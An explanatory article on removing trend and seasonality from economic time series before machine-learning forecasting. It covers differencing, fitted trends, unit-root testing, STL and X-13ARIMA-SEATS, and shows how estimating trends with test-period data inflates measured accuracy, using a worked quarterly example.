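# Removing trend and seasonality from economic series before machine-learning forecasts, and how it can inflate measured accuracy

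## Trends, seasonal patterns and out-of-sample forecasts

Forecasters can detrend and seasonally adjust a time series, a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, before fitting a model to it. Detrending removes long-run growth or decline, and seasonal adjustment removes the pattern that recurs every year. Output, employment and retail sales usually grow over decades, and they rise and fall within each year with holidays, weather and the school calendar. The forecaster fits a model to the adjusted series, then restores the trend and seasonal pattern in the model's forecast.

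Forecasters removed trends and seasonal patterns from economic series before they used machine learning, in which a program learns a forecasting rule from past examples. Machine learning has given the practice a new use, because some popular methods cannot project a trend forward on their own. But the removed trend is an estimate, and if that estimate uses data from the test period, the method will look more accurate than it is.

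### The parts of a series

Economists and statisticians commonly treat each observation as a combination of three components. The trend is the slow movement of the series, the seasonal component is the pattern that repeats with the calendar, and the remainder is whatever those two leave over. OTexts' *Time series components*, a section of the online textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, gives two ways of combining them. In the additive form, the value $y_t$ at date $t$ is a sum of trend, seasonal component and remainder:

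$$y_t = T_t + S_t + R_t$$

In the multiplicative form it is their product:

$$y_t = T_t \times S_t \times R_t$$

The additive form suits a series whose seasonal swings stay the same size as the series grows. If the swings grow in proportion to the level, as they often do in economic data, the multiplicative form fits better. Taking logarithms makes the multiplicative form additive, since $\log y_t = \log T_t + \log S_t + \log R_t$, so a forecaster can log the data and then use additive methods.

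Subtracting the seasonal component, or dividing by it in the multiplicative case, gives the seasonally adjusted series. The textbook's example is monthly unemployment. School leavers looking for work push the figure up at the same time every year, and most analysts want to remove that effect to see the state of the economy. The adjusted series still contains the remainder, so it is not smooth.

Nobody observes trend and seasonality directly. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that neither has a precise formal definition, and that people usually mean some smoothed version of the data. Two smoothing methods can therefore give different trends for the same series.

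An invented quarterly series, simple enough to check by hand, will serve as the running example:

$$y_t = 100 + 2t + s_t$$

Here $t$ counts quarters from 1, and the seasonal effect $s_t$ is +4, −6, 0 and +2 in the first to fourth quarters of the year. These effects sum to zero. The series is additive, so the second-quarter dip is 6 units every year. In a multiplicative series, the dip would stay at about 5.8 per cent of the trend, growing from 6 units at the start, when the trend is 104, to about 11 units by quarter 46, when the trend is 192. The example has no remainder, which is unrealistic but ensures that any forecast error comes from the method and not from chance.

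Quarters 1 to 40 are for training a model and quarters 41 to 48 for testing it. The table gives the last training year and both test years.

| Quarter of the year | Seasonal effect | Quarters 37–40 (training) | Quarters 41–44 (test) | Quarters 45–48 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4 | 178 | 186 | 194 |
| Second | −6 | 170 | 178 | 186 |
| Third | 0 | 178 | 186 | 194 |
| Fourth | +2 | 182 | 190 | 198 |

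The highest training value is 182, and seven of the eight test values lie above it.

### Two kinds of trend

A straight line like $100 + 2t$ is only one way for a series to grow. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, compare two standard cases, leaving seasonality aside. A trend-stationary series varies around a fixed function of time:

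$$y_t = \phi + \gamma t + u_t$$

The intercept $\phi$ and slope $\gamma$ are constants and $u_t$ is a disturbance that does not accumulate. A difference-stationary series has stable period-to-period changes instead:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

In each period, the series changes by an average step $\mu$, called the drift, plus a shock $\varepsilon_t$. Each value builds on the previous one, so every shock stays in the level permanently.

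At date $n$, the forecast for $h$ periods ahead is $\phi + \gamma(n+h)$ if the series is trend-stationary, which is a point on the trend line regardless of the latest observation. If the series is difference-stationary, the forecast is $y_n + \mu h$, which starts from the latest level and adds the drift. Suppose a strike cuts the value for quarter 40 of the example from 182 to 177. A forecaster who treats the series as trend-stationary still forecasts 186 for quarter 41. One who treats it as difference-stationary, with the same seasonal effects and a drift of 2, forecasts 181, and every later forecast is also 5 lower than it would have been without the strike.

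Forecast uncertainty also differs between the two cases. If the forecaster knows the constants, the forecast error for a trend-stationary series has variance $\sigma_u^2$, the variance of a single disturbance, at every horizon. For a difference-stationary series, the variance at horizon $h$ is $h\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, because the error is the sum of $h$ separate shocks, each with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Estimating the constants adds a term that grows with the square of the horizon in both cases, because any error in the estimated slope is multiplied by the horizon.

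Clements and Hendry calculate how much choosing the wrong trend model increases forecast error. If a trend-stationary series is forecast from its latest level, the forecast includes the latest disturbance and misses the future one. Its mean squared error is therefore about double that of the right model, and stays near double at all horizons if the constants are known. If a line is instead fitted to a difference-stationary series, the forecast starts from the line, which can be far from the latest level. With 40 quarters of training data and estimated constants, their approximate formulas put the mean squared error at about 6.4 times that of the right model one quarter ahead, but only about 1.8 times at eight quarters, when accumulated shocks dominate the errors of both forecasts. So at short horizons, wrongly forecasting from the latest level increases the error less than wrongly fitting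 a line.

Forecasters often cannot tell from the data whether a series is trend-stationary or difference-stationary. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, describe the two kinds of series as close to statistically indistinguishable in samples of ordinary length. The example series is trend-stationary by construction, but with a real series the forecaster has to choose without being sure which kind it is.

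### Training, validation and test periods

An out-of-sample forecast is one tested on observations later than those used to fit the model. Forecasters usually divide the data, in time order, into training, validation and test periods. They fit the model on the training period, use the validation period to compare versions of the model, for instance with different settings, and leave the test period untouched until the end. In the example, quarters 33 to 40 could be held back for validation.

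The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster may use, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the date being forecast. With a fixed origin at quarter 40, the forecaster produces all eight test forecasts at once, one to eight quarters ahead. With a rolling origin, the forecaster predicts quarter 41 from data through quarter 40, adds the actual value for quarter 41 to the known data, predicts quarter 42, and so on. Hewamalage and colleagues prefer a rolling origin for most practical work, since a fixed origin yields only one forecast per horizon from a single series and its errors may reflect one unusual period. They also warn that a rolling origin is easier to get wrong, because test observations legitimately enter the training data at each step.

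Most machine-learning models have no built-in way to represent time, so the forecaster supplies information about the past as features, the input variables from which a model computes its forecast. The most common are lagged values. Lag 1 is the previous observation, and in quarterly data lag 4 is the seasonal lag, the value one year earlier. With four lags, the first training example in the invented series pairs the values for quarters 1 to 4 (106, 98, 106 and 110) with the target, the value for quarter 5 (114). Each subsequent example starts one quarter later, so the 40 training quarters yield 36 examples.

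To forecast quarter 41, the model receives 178, 170, 178 and 182 and should return 186. No training example has a target that high, so a decision tree, whose forecasts are averages of training targets, cannot forecast 186. For quarter 42, if the origin is still quarter 40, lag 1 has not been observed yet, so the forecaster must either feed the model its own forecast for quarter 41 or train a separate model for the two-quarter horizon.

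### Two measures of accuracy

An average error of 8 means little without knowing the size and variability of the series. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which divides the forecast error by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data. The naive forecast is normally the no-change forecast, that the next value will equal the last one. For training data ending at $n$ and forecasts $\hat{y}$ over $h$ periods,

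$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\left|y_{n+k}-\hat{y}_{n+k}\right|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}\left|y_t-y_{t-1}\right|}$$

A MASE of 2 means that the mean absolute forecast error is twice that of one-step no-change forecasts on the training data. The MASE formula printed by Hewamalage and colleagues omits the absolute value in the numerator, presumably by mistake, which would let errors of opposite sign cancel.

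In the training quarters of the example, the series moves by −8, +8, +4 and +4 in turn, so the MASE denominator, the average absolute change from one quarter to the next, is 6.05. Forecasting 182 for all eight test quarters gives an average absolute error of 8 and a MASE of 1.32. If the same no-change rule is applied with a rolling origin, always forecasting one quarter ahead, the average error is 6 and the MASE is 0.99. The second score is lower only because the forecasting task is easier, and it is the same one-quarter-ahead task that the denominator is based on. Hewamalage and colleagues note that at long horizons a MASE above 1 need not mean that a method is worse than the no-change forecast over the same horizon. Some forecasters scale instead by the error of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from a year earlier. That would make the denominator 8 and the fixed-origin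 score exactly 1, so MASE values from two studies are comparable only if the denominators match.

The second measure, out-of-sample R-squared, compares squared errors with those of a benchmark forecast $b_t$ over the test period:

$$R^2_{\text{oos}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \left(y_t-\hat{y}_t\right)^2}{\sum_t \left(y_t-b_t\right)^2}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the benchmark scores 0, and there is no lower limit. However, the benchmark $b_t$ varies between sources. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) uses the average of the training data. In finance, the convention goes back to *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008), which uses the historical average return. The *r2_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses the average of whatever actual values the user supplies. In a test,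 this is the average of the test period, which no forecaster could have known at the forecast origin.

The choice between the training average and the test average as the benchmark may matter little for stock returns, which have no strong trend, but it matters a great deal for a growing series. In the example, the training average is 141 and the test average is 189. A forecast of 182 for every test quarter has an R-squared of 0.96 against the training average and −1.4 against the test average. Hawinkel and colleagues derive their measure by assuming that new observations have the same expected value as the training data, which is not true of a series with a trend.

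### Leakage

Leakage means building or testing a forecast with information that was not available at the forecast origin. Trend leakage is leakage through a trend or seasonal component estimated with later data.

"Trend leakage" is a convenient label, not an established term, and most of the names used in the literature are broader. Hewamalage and colleagues use "data leakage", and count smoothing or decomposing a whole series before splitting it into training and test periods among its less direct forms. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting with language models, uses "feature leakage" for inputs unavailable at the time of the decision, which can include figures that a statistical office later revised. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*, a finance paper, uses "look-ahead information".

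## Ways of removing a trend and putting it back

A forecaster who removes a trend also needs to put it back into the forecast with an inverse transformation, because someone planning next year's budget wants sales in their original units, not as deviations from a line. Each inverse transformation relies on an assumption about how the trend will continue.

### Subtracting a fitted line

The forecaster fits a straight line to the training period by least squares, which picks the intercept $\hat{a}$ and slope $\hat{b}$ that minimise the squared gaps between line and data. The model then trains on the remainder:

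$$r_t = y_t - (\hat{a} + \hat{b}t)$$

With a forecast origin at date $n$, the inverse adds the line's value at the future date to the forecast remainder:

$$\hat{y}_{n+h} = \hat{a} + \hat{b}(n+h) + \hat{r}_{n+h}$$

Subtracting a fitted line and adding it back to the forecasts assumes that the series is trend-stationary and that the same line continues. In the example series, least squares on the 40 training quarters recovers the line $100 + 2t$ exactly, because the invented seasonal effects are uncorrelated with time. The remainder is the seasonal pattern +4, −6, 0, +2, which stays in the same range in the test years, so a decision tree can forecast it.

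A slope estimated from real data is never exact. A least-squares line always passes through the average point of the training data, here a value of 141 at quarter 20.5, so the error caused by a wrong slope grows with distance from that point. A slope of 2.1 instead of 2 would put the line 2.05 too high at quarter 41 and 2.75 too high at quarter 48.

Forecasters also subtract smoother or more local trends. Economists often use the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which smooths using observations before and after each date, or Hamilton's alternative, a regression on past values. Some users of tree models subtract the mean of the input window.

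### First differences

Differencing replaces each value by its change from the previous period, $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. The inverse adds the forecast changes to the last known level:

$$\hat{y}_{n+h} = y_n + \sum_{k=1}^{h} \Delta\hat{y}_{n+k}$$

Differencing assumes that the series is difference-stationary. In the example, the changes repeat every year as +4, −8, +8 and +4, so a model that has learned this pattern starts from 182, the value for quarter 40, and adds the changes one at a time. The table compares the resulting forecasts with the fitted line for the first test year.

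| Quarter | Fitted line | Forecast remainder | Line plus remainder | Forecast change | Running level from 182 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 182 | +4 | 186 | +4 | 186 |
| 42 | 184 | −6 | 178 | −8 | 178 |
| 43 | 186 | 0 | 186 | +8 | 186 |
| 44 | 188 | +2 | 190 | +4 | 190 |

Both methods recover the actual values, provided the sum starts from the right value. Starting from 178, the value for quarter 39, would make every forecast 4 too low, so Malla and Hu insist on starting from the last training value.

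A forecast looks better than it is if the forecaster adds each forecast change to the actual previous value from the test period. This produces eight one-quarter-ahead forecasts, which is an easier task, and reporting them as an eight-quarter forecast is leakage.

Undoing differencing takes a running sum, so forecast errors accumulate over the horizon. If a model forecasts every change 0.5 too high, its forecast of the level is 0.5 too high at quarter 41 and 4 too high at quarter 48. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of the horizon.

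### Growth rates and fractional differences

Many economic series grow by a fairly steady percentage and not by a steady amount. For these, forecasters difference the logarithm:

$$g_t = \log y_t - \log y_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{y}_{n+h} = y_n \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{h}\hat{g}_{n+k}\right)$$

The log difference is close to the growth rate. From 182 to 186 it is 0.0217, while the exact growth is 2.2 per cent. Log differencing assumes that growth rates are stable, and forecast errors compound when the level is rebuilt. If the forecast log difference is 0.005 too high in every quarter, the level is 4.1 per cent too high after eight quarters.

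The inverse also introduces a small bias. Taking the exponential of a mean forecast in logs gives the median of the possible outcomes, which is below their mean. If the shocks are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the forecaster can correct this by multiplying by $\exp(h\sigma^2/2)$. At eight quarters, the correction is 0.04 per cent if the shocks have a standard deviation of 1 per cent a quarter, and about 1 per cent if it is 5 per cent.

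FRED-MD, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's collection of monthly US series, comes with a recommended transformation for each series. Kejriwal and Yu, in *Generalised Forecast Averaging in Autoregressions with a Near Unit Root*, list the seven options, which include leaving the series unchanged, differencing it, differencing its logarithm, and differencing its logarithm twice.

Fractional differencing is a compromise between leaving a series alone and differencing it. Writing $B$ for a shift back by one period, the transformed value is

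$$(1-B)^d y_t = y_t - d\,y_{t-1} - \frac{d(1-d)}{2}\,y_{t-2} - \dots$$

Fractional differencing applies $(1-B)^d$ to a series, where $B$ shifts it back one period. At $d=1$ this is the ordinary first difference. At $d=0.4$ the forecaster subtracts 0.4 of the previous value, 0.12 of the one before, 0.064 of the one before that, and so on with shrinking weights. The inverse, $(1-B)^{-d}$, needs the whole history of the series, not just its last level. The method suits series with long memory, in which shocks fade very slowly. Malla and Hu estimate $d$ from the training data and keep it below 0.5, the limit for a stationary series. With $d$ that low, a straight-line trend becomes a slightly flatter curve, so the method does not remove growth.

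### When the method does not match the series

Go back to the strike that cuts the value for quarter 40 from 182 to 177, and suppose that quarter 41 returns to 186. The original series has one low value. The differenced series has two odd ones, a change of −1 followed by a change of +9, where both should have been +4. In general, differencing a trend-stationary series gives

$$\Delta y_t = \gamma + u_t - u_{t-1}$$

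so each disturbance enters once with a plus sign and again, one period later, with a minus sign. Statisticians call the second appearance a negative moving-average component, and the practice that creates it over-differencing. If the disturbances are unrelated to each other, successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. In a simulated trend-stationary series, Malla and Hu measured −0.43 after differencing and 0.06 after subtracting a fitted line.

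The differenced data keep the slope, as the average change, but lose the position of the line. After a value 5 below trend, the next change should be 5 larger than usual, and a forecast that always uses the average change misses this. This causes the doubled squared error that Clements and Hendry derived. A model that also uses a finite number of past changes can recover part of the loss, but not all of it. With the best weights on $p$ past changes, its one-step squared error is $(p+2)/(p+1)$ times that of the fitted line, which is 1.5 times with one past change and 1.2 times with four.

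The opposite error is to subtract a line from a difference-stationary series. The line removes the average drift but leaves the accumulated shocks (the stochastic trend), so the remainder still wanders as the original series did. The squared error relative to the right model grows with the length of the sample. By Clements and Hendry's formula, the one-step-ahead ratio is 6.4 with 40 observations and about 28 with 200. With the sample fixed, the ratio falls towards 1.2 as the horizon lengthens.

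Software does not warn the forecaster about either mistake. Clements and Hendry fitted a line to difference-stationary series in one simulation, with 100 observations and growth of 2.5 per cent per period. The usual formula put the standard error of the slope at 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates varied by 0.51 across simulations, about twelve times as much. When they differenced trend-stationary series, the reported standard error was about ten times too large. A regression of a random walk on time can also show a misleadingly good fit.

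Differencing has an advantage when a shift is permanent, a case these calculations leave out. Suppose the strike closes a factory for good, so that the series stays 5 lower. Forecasts from differences start from 177 and are correct from quarter 41 on. The refitted line drops by only 0.5 at quarter 41, so it is 4.5 too high. Clements and Hendry had found in earlier work that models which impose a unit root forecast better after such breaks as the forecast origin moves forward.

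### Testing before forecasting

It would help to know which kind of series one has. Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, write both kinds in a single form:

$$y_t = a + bt + x_t, \qquad x_t = \rho\, x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

If $\rho$ equals 1, the series has a unit root and is difference-stationary. If $\rho$ is at least 0 but below 1, the series is trend-stationary, though shocks may take many periods to fade. The Dickey–Fuller test regresses the change in the series on a constant, time and the previous level. The coefficient on the previous level estimates $\rho - 1$. The forecaster rejects the unit root if this estimate divided by its standard error is below −3.41, the threshold at the 5 per cent level in large samples.

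When $\rho$ is slightly below 1, shocks fade so slowly that ten years of data can hardly show whether they fade completely. With $\rho = 0.97$ in quarterly data, 30 per cent of a shock remains after ten years, and with $\rho = 0.99$, 67 per cent remains. How easily the data can distinguish $\rho$ from 1 depends roughly on the number of observations multiplied by $\rho - 1$, so $\rho = 0.99$ needs ten times as much data as $\rho = 0.90$ to be distinguished from 1 equally well. The extra data must come from a longer history, because sampling the same period more often does not help. Monthly data triple the observations, but a quarterly $\rho$ of 0.97 becomes a monthly $\rho$ of 0.99, so the product stays at about −1.2 for a ten-year sample.

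When a forecaster tests many series for unit roots, some tests will go wrong by chance, a problem that *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* (2019) discusses. If all of 123 monthly series had unit roots, a 5 per cent test would still be expected to reject the unit root in about six of them.

When a series is near the boundary between trend-stationary and difference-stationary, choosing the wrong model often reduces forecast accuracy very little, according to Clements and Hendry, and sometimes improves it. They simulated trend-stationary series whose disturbances faded slowly ($\rho = 0.9$) and found that the differenced model, with one parameter to estimate, forecast more accurately than the correct model, with three, in samples of fewer than 50 observations. For difference-stationary series whose changes had a strong negative moving-average component,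 the fitted line forecast more accurately than the correct model in samples of fewer than 100. The correct model can do worse because it has more parameters to estimate or is harder to estimate well.

Their one real data set, UK net national income from 1870 to 1993, is less reassuring about the plain line. The plain line was the least accurate of four models at horizons up to 50 years, while a line with an autoregressive error was competitive with the differenced models. The plain line did better at longer horizons, but those results rest on few forecasts. The reassuring result therefore applies to models that allow for persistence, or to very long horizons, and not to a plain line used to forecast a difference-stationary series one quarter ahead.

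Diebold and Kilian argue that the distinction does matter for forecasting. They simulated series with a slope and shocks taken from US postwar quarterly output, then compared always differencing, never differencing (fitting an autoregression with a trend to the levels), and letting a Dickey–Fuller test decide. The samples ran from 25 to 1,000 observations and the forecast horizons from 1 to 100 periods.

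Always differencing did better than one might expect. Even with a true root of 0.99, where differencing is wrong, the model in levels was more accurate only in samples above about 600 observations, and then only slightly. In small samples, least squares tends to estimate $\rho$ too low, and occasionally it gives an estimate above 1, which makes the forecasts explode. Imposing a unit root avoids both problems. With long samples and lower roots, differencing loses more accuracy than it gains, and at long horizons its squared error approaches double that of the forecast in levels.

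Testing first matched or beat always differencing at almost every sample size and horizon. The test's low power helps, because when $\rho$ is close to 1 the test seldom rejects a unit root, so the forecaster differences, which is usually the better choice in a small sample. Testing first did not always beat never differencing. With roots of 0.9 and 0.97, it did worse in samples long enough for the levels model to work but too short for the test to detect that the root was below 1. Diebold and Kilian recommend testing if the root is at least 0.97 for quarterly data or 0.99 for monthly data. They admit that this looks circular, since nobody knows the root. But estimates for macroeconomic series usually exceed those thresholds and, if anything, are biased downwards, so they recommend testing for virtually all trending macroeconomic series.

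Hansen (2010), in *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that testing first beats the unrestricted levels model only when the root is very close to 1, and is worse over most of the range he studied, sometimes by a wide margin. He attributes the difference to Diebold and Kilian's focus on roots either very near 1 or far from it, where testing works well, and on long horizons, whereas he analyzes only one-step-ahead forecasts. He proposes averaging the forecasts from the unrestricted model and the model that imposes a unit root, with weights that depend on how well each fits. This had lower risk than the unrestricted model at every root.

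Kejriwal and Yu compared these approaches on 123 US monthly series, forecasting one month ahead from 1970 to 2018. A version of Hansen's averaging had lower squared error than testing first in 78 per cent of the series. Part of that gain came from averaging over the number of lags, which on its own beat testing in 59 per cent. The evidence favours averaging at short horizons, while Diebold and Kilian's case for testing is strongest at longer ones. A forecaster can also skip the test and compare the transformations on a validation period, as Malla and Hu did.

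### Detrending first or estimating everything together

Someone who has settled on a trend line still has to decide when to fit it. One option is to subtract the line and then estimate $\rho$ from the remainder. The other is to estimate trend and persistence in a single regression:

$$y_t = k_1 + k_2 t + \rho\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Ng and Vogelsang (2002), in *Forecasting autoregressive time series in the presence of deterministic components*, showed that with strongly persistent data the two-step forecasts are much less precise than those from the single regression. They also found that, in large samples, the distribution of the two-step forecast errors has two peaks.

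The two-step forecast shows where the peaks come from:

$$\hat{y}_{n+1} = \hat{a} + \hat{b}(n+1) + \hat{\rho}\left[y_n - (\hat{a} + \hat{b}n)\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the gap between the last observation and the line. Suppose the true root is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, a typical underestimate in a small sample. The forecast should not move towards the line at all, but it moves down by 1 if the last observation lies 10 above the line and up by 1 if it lies 10 below. The sign of the error depends on which side of the line the series ended, so the errors cluster on both sides of zero.

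In the single regression, least squares adjusts $k_1$ and $k_2$ to $\hat{\rho}$ so that the one-step errors average zero over the training period and have no trend. This offsets part of the false pull towards the line. The second step of the two-step method has no constant or time term, so it cannot make this correction.

A forecaster who subtracts a line and then trains a machine-learning model on lags of the remainder is using the two-step method. Ng and Vogelsang studied linear autoregressions, so the loss of accuracy may be larger or smaller with other models, but the line is just as badly placed. A decision tree cannot simply use the single-regression method instead, because a time index does not let it extrapolate.

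A better line is another remedy. Generalised least squares allows for the persistence of the errors when it fits the trend, and Kejriwal and Yu set out the usual procedure:

1. Run the single regression to get a first estimate of $\rho$.
2. Subtract that estimate times the previous value from each observation, and do the same to the constant and the time index. Keep the first observation as it is.
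3. Regress the transformed series on the transformed constant and time index to get the intercept and slope of the trend.
4. Subtract this trend from the original data and fit the autoregression to what remains.
5. Forecast, and add the trend back.

If the estimate of $\rho$ in step 1 is 0, the result is the ordinary least-squares line. If the estimate is 1, the line runs through the first and last observations, so the gap at the forecast origin is zero and the forecast is the last level plus the average change, as with first differences. Generalised least squares therefore moves between the two methods depending on how persistent the data are.

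Fitting the trend by generalised least squares helps little when the root is well below 1, because in long samples of such series ordinary least squares estimates the line just as precisely. It helps when the root is near 1. Ng and Vogelsang made real-time forecasts of 15 macroeconomic series and found that those based on generalised least squares tended to be more accurate than those based on ordinary least squares, especially when a unit-root test had rejected non-stationarity. For highly persistent series, they reported that combining generalised least squares with such a test could reduce errors sharply.

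The larger comparison by Kejriwal and Yu supports the method but suggests modest gains. Without a unit-root test, generalised least squares beat the single regression in 99 of the 123 series. It lowered the squared error by between 0.6 and 3.3 per cent for eight headline series, including industrial production, employment and consumer prices. When they tested for a unit root first, it beat the single regression in only 62 of the 123 series, about half.

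## Ways of removing seasonality from economic series

Subtracting the trend line from the example series leaves a pattern of +4, −6, 0 and +2 that repeats every year. A forecaster can remove this pattern too or leave it for the model to learn. The four common ways to remove it are subtracting the value from a year earlier, regressing on indicators for the month or quarter, smoothing with a procedure called STL, and running X-13ARIMA-SEATS, the program most statistical agencies use. They differ mainly in how much the estimated pattern can change from year to year.

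### Seasonal differencing

Seasonal differencing replaces each value by its change from the same season a year earlier. With $m$ seasons in a year (4 for quarterly data, 12 for monthly), the transformed value is $y_t - y_{t-m}$. In the example, the two seasonal effects cancel because both values belong to the same quarter, and four quarters of trend add 8:

$$y_t - y_{t-4} = \left[100 + 2t + s_t\right] - \left[100 + 2(t-4) + s_{t-4}\right] = 8$$

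The difference is 8 at every date, so one operation has removed both trend and seasonality. The inverse transformation adds the forecast change $\hat{d}$ to the value one year before the target date:

$$\hat{y}_{n+h} = \hat{y}_{n+h-m} + \hat{d}_{n+h}$$

The first term on the right is an actual value from before the forecast origin for horizons up to a year, and an earlier forecast for longer horizons.

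| Quarter | Value a year earlier | Forecast change | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 178 (actual) | 8 | 186 | 186 |
| 42 | 170 (actual) | 8 | 178 | 178 |
| 43 | 178 (actual) | 8 | 186 | 186 |
| 44 | 182 (actual) | 8 | 190 | 190 |
| 45 | 186 (forecast) | 8 | 194 | 194 |
| 46 | 178 (forecast) | 8 | 186 | 186 |
| 47 | 186 (forecast) | 8 | 194 | 194 |
| 48 | 190 (forecast) | 8 | 198 | 198 |

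Errors accumulate more slowly with seasonal differences than with first differences. If every forecast change is 0.5 too high, the forecast level under seasonal differencing is 0.5 too high in the first test year and 1 too high in the second. Under first differencing, it is 4 too high by quarter 48.

Seasonal differencing lets the seasonal pattern change freely, because it always uses the latest year as the pattern. But the forecast then repeats any one-off disturbance in that year. If a strike cuts quarter 40 to 177, the forecasts for quarters 44 and 48 are 5 too low, while the other six forecasts are unaffected. If the series varies around a fixed trend and a fixed seasonal pattern, repeating last year's disturbance doubles the squared error, as over-differencing does for a series without seasonality.

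In a difference-stationary series, the change over four quarters is the sum of four quarterly shocks plus drift. When a forecaster predicts next quarter's annual change, three of those shocks have already happened. Predicting the average annual change ignores them, which makes the one-quarter-ahead squared error four times that of a forecast from the latest level. A model that also uses recent values can avoid this extra error.

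Some series need a first difference as well as a seasonal one because their annual change wanders. In the example, the double difference is zero everywhere. An unnecessary first difference adds noise. If disturbances are unrelated across periods, the double difference combines four of them, so its noise has four times the variance of a single disturbance, compared with twice for the seasonal difference alone.

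### Regression on month or quarter indicators

An indicator is a variable that equals 1 in its own season and 0 in every other. The forecaster regresses the training data on a time trend and one indicator per quarter:

$$y_t = bt + \sum_{q=1}^{4} c_q D_{q,t} + r_t$$

The regression has no separate constant because the four indicators add up to 1 in every quarter, so a constant would duplicate them. In the example, least squares gives a slope of 2 and indicator coefficients of 104, 94, 100 and 102. The seasonal effects are the deviations of these coefficients from their average of 100. The forecaster subtracts the effects before fitting the model, then adds the effect for the quarter being forecast back to the model's forecast.

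The regression has to include the trend. Plain quarterly averages over the 40 training quarters differ from the overall average by +1, −7, +1 and +5 instead of +4, −6, 0 and +2, because the upward trend raises later quarters of each year relative to earlier ones.

This method uses one set of seasonal effects for the whole training period, so the pattern cannot change. That helps when the pattern is stable. For example, the same strike in quarter 40 lowers the fourth-quarter forecasts by about 0.9 instead of 5, and the forecasts for other quarters by about 0.4. The method works less well when the pattern shifts. If Christmas shopping moves gradually from December into November, for instance, the estimate averages old and new habits.

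Indicators also remove only differences in average level between seasons. *Structural Periodic Vector Autoregressions* (2024) examines unadjusted monthly data on industrial production, inflation and the federal funds rate, and finds that periodic behaviour remains after subtracting monthly means. The paper instead lets the model's coefficients differ by month, which raises the number of lag coefficients in a model with three variables and one lag from 9 to 108.

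### STL

STL stands for seasonal-trend decomposition using loess, and Robert Cleveland and colleagues published it in 1990. Loess is local regression: to smooth the value at one date, it fits a line to nearby observations, giving closer ones more weight, and takes the height of the line at that date. STL alternates between estimating the trend and estimating the seasonal component. Combining the accounts in *Correlation recurrent units* (2022) and *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022), one pass goes as follows:

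1. Subtract the current trend estimate from the data. In the first pass this estimate is zero.
2. Split the result into one subseries per season (all first quarters, all second quarters and so on). Smooth each with loess and extend it by a year at both ends.
3. Put the subseries back in date order and smooth them with moving averages and loess, to find any trend still in them.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2. This gives the seasonal component.
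5. Subtract the seasonal component from the original data.
6. Smooth what remains with loess to get a new trend, and return to step 1.

One pass is enough for the example series. The first-quarter values (106, 114 and so on up to 178) lie on a straight line, so loess leaves them unchanged and extends the line to 98 and 186. Averaging over four quarters in step 3 cancels the seasonal effects and leaves $100 + 2t$, so step 4 returns them exactly as +4, −6, 0 and +2.

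STL has an outer loop that limits the effect of outliers. After each set of passes, it computes the remainder and gives observations with large remainders less weight in the next set, as *Research on Metro Transportation Flow Prediction Based on the STL-GRU Combined Model* (2025) describes. A quarter disrupted by a strike would then have little influence on the seasonal estimate.

The user chooses how quickly STL lets the seasonal pattern change. Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2021), in *MSTL*, explain that a short seasonal window suits a pattern that changes quickly and a long one suits a steady pattern, while the "periodic" setting in the R version keeps the pattern fixed. With that setting, STL's seasonal component behaves much like the one from the indicator regression.

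STL gives a seasonal component for past dates only, so the inverse transformation needs a forecast of it. OTexts' *Forecasting with decomposition* describes the usual solution, which is to repeat the last estimated year and forecast the adjusted series $A_t$ with any non-seasonal method. statsmodels' *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS (STL)*, the documentation of a Python library, gives the formula:

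$$\hat{y}_{n+h} = \hat{A}_{n+h} + \hat{S}_{n-k}, \qquad k = m - h + m\left\lfloor \frac{h-1}{m} \right\rfloor$$

For quarter 41 in the example, $h$ is 1 and $k$ is 3, so the forecast uses the seasonal effect of quarter 37, the latest first quarter.

STL is additive, so forecasters take logarithms first when a series' seasonal swings are proportional to its level. It also does not automatically adjust for the number of working days in a month (*STL decomposition*, same textbook).

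### X-13ARIMA-SEATS

X-13ARIMA-SEATS is the U.S. Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment program. Saad and Walker (2026) write in *Probabilistic Seasonality* that the vast majority of governments use it, and name Eurostat and Statistics Canada among its users. *Seasonal Adjustment Methodology for National Labor Force Statistics*, by Tiller, Evans and Monsell, describes four steps for adjusting US labour-force data: fitting a time-series model, correcting and extending the data with it, splitting the result into components, and testing the adjustment.

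The model in the first step is a regression with time-series errors, which the program's documentation calls regARIMA:

$$(1-B)^d(1-B^m)^D\left(y_t - \sum_i \beta_i x_{i,t}\right) = w_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the series or its logarithm, and the $x_{i,t}$ are variables for outliers and calendar effects. After subtracting their estimated effects, the program takes $d$ ordinary and $D$ seasonal differences. The result, $w_t$, is stationary and depends on its own past values and past shocks. X-13's default, the "airline model", takes one difference of each kind and adds two moving-average terms, one for the previous month's shock and one for the shock a year earlier. These terms offset some of the noise that double differencing creates.

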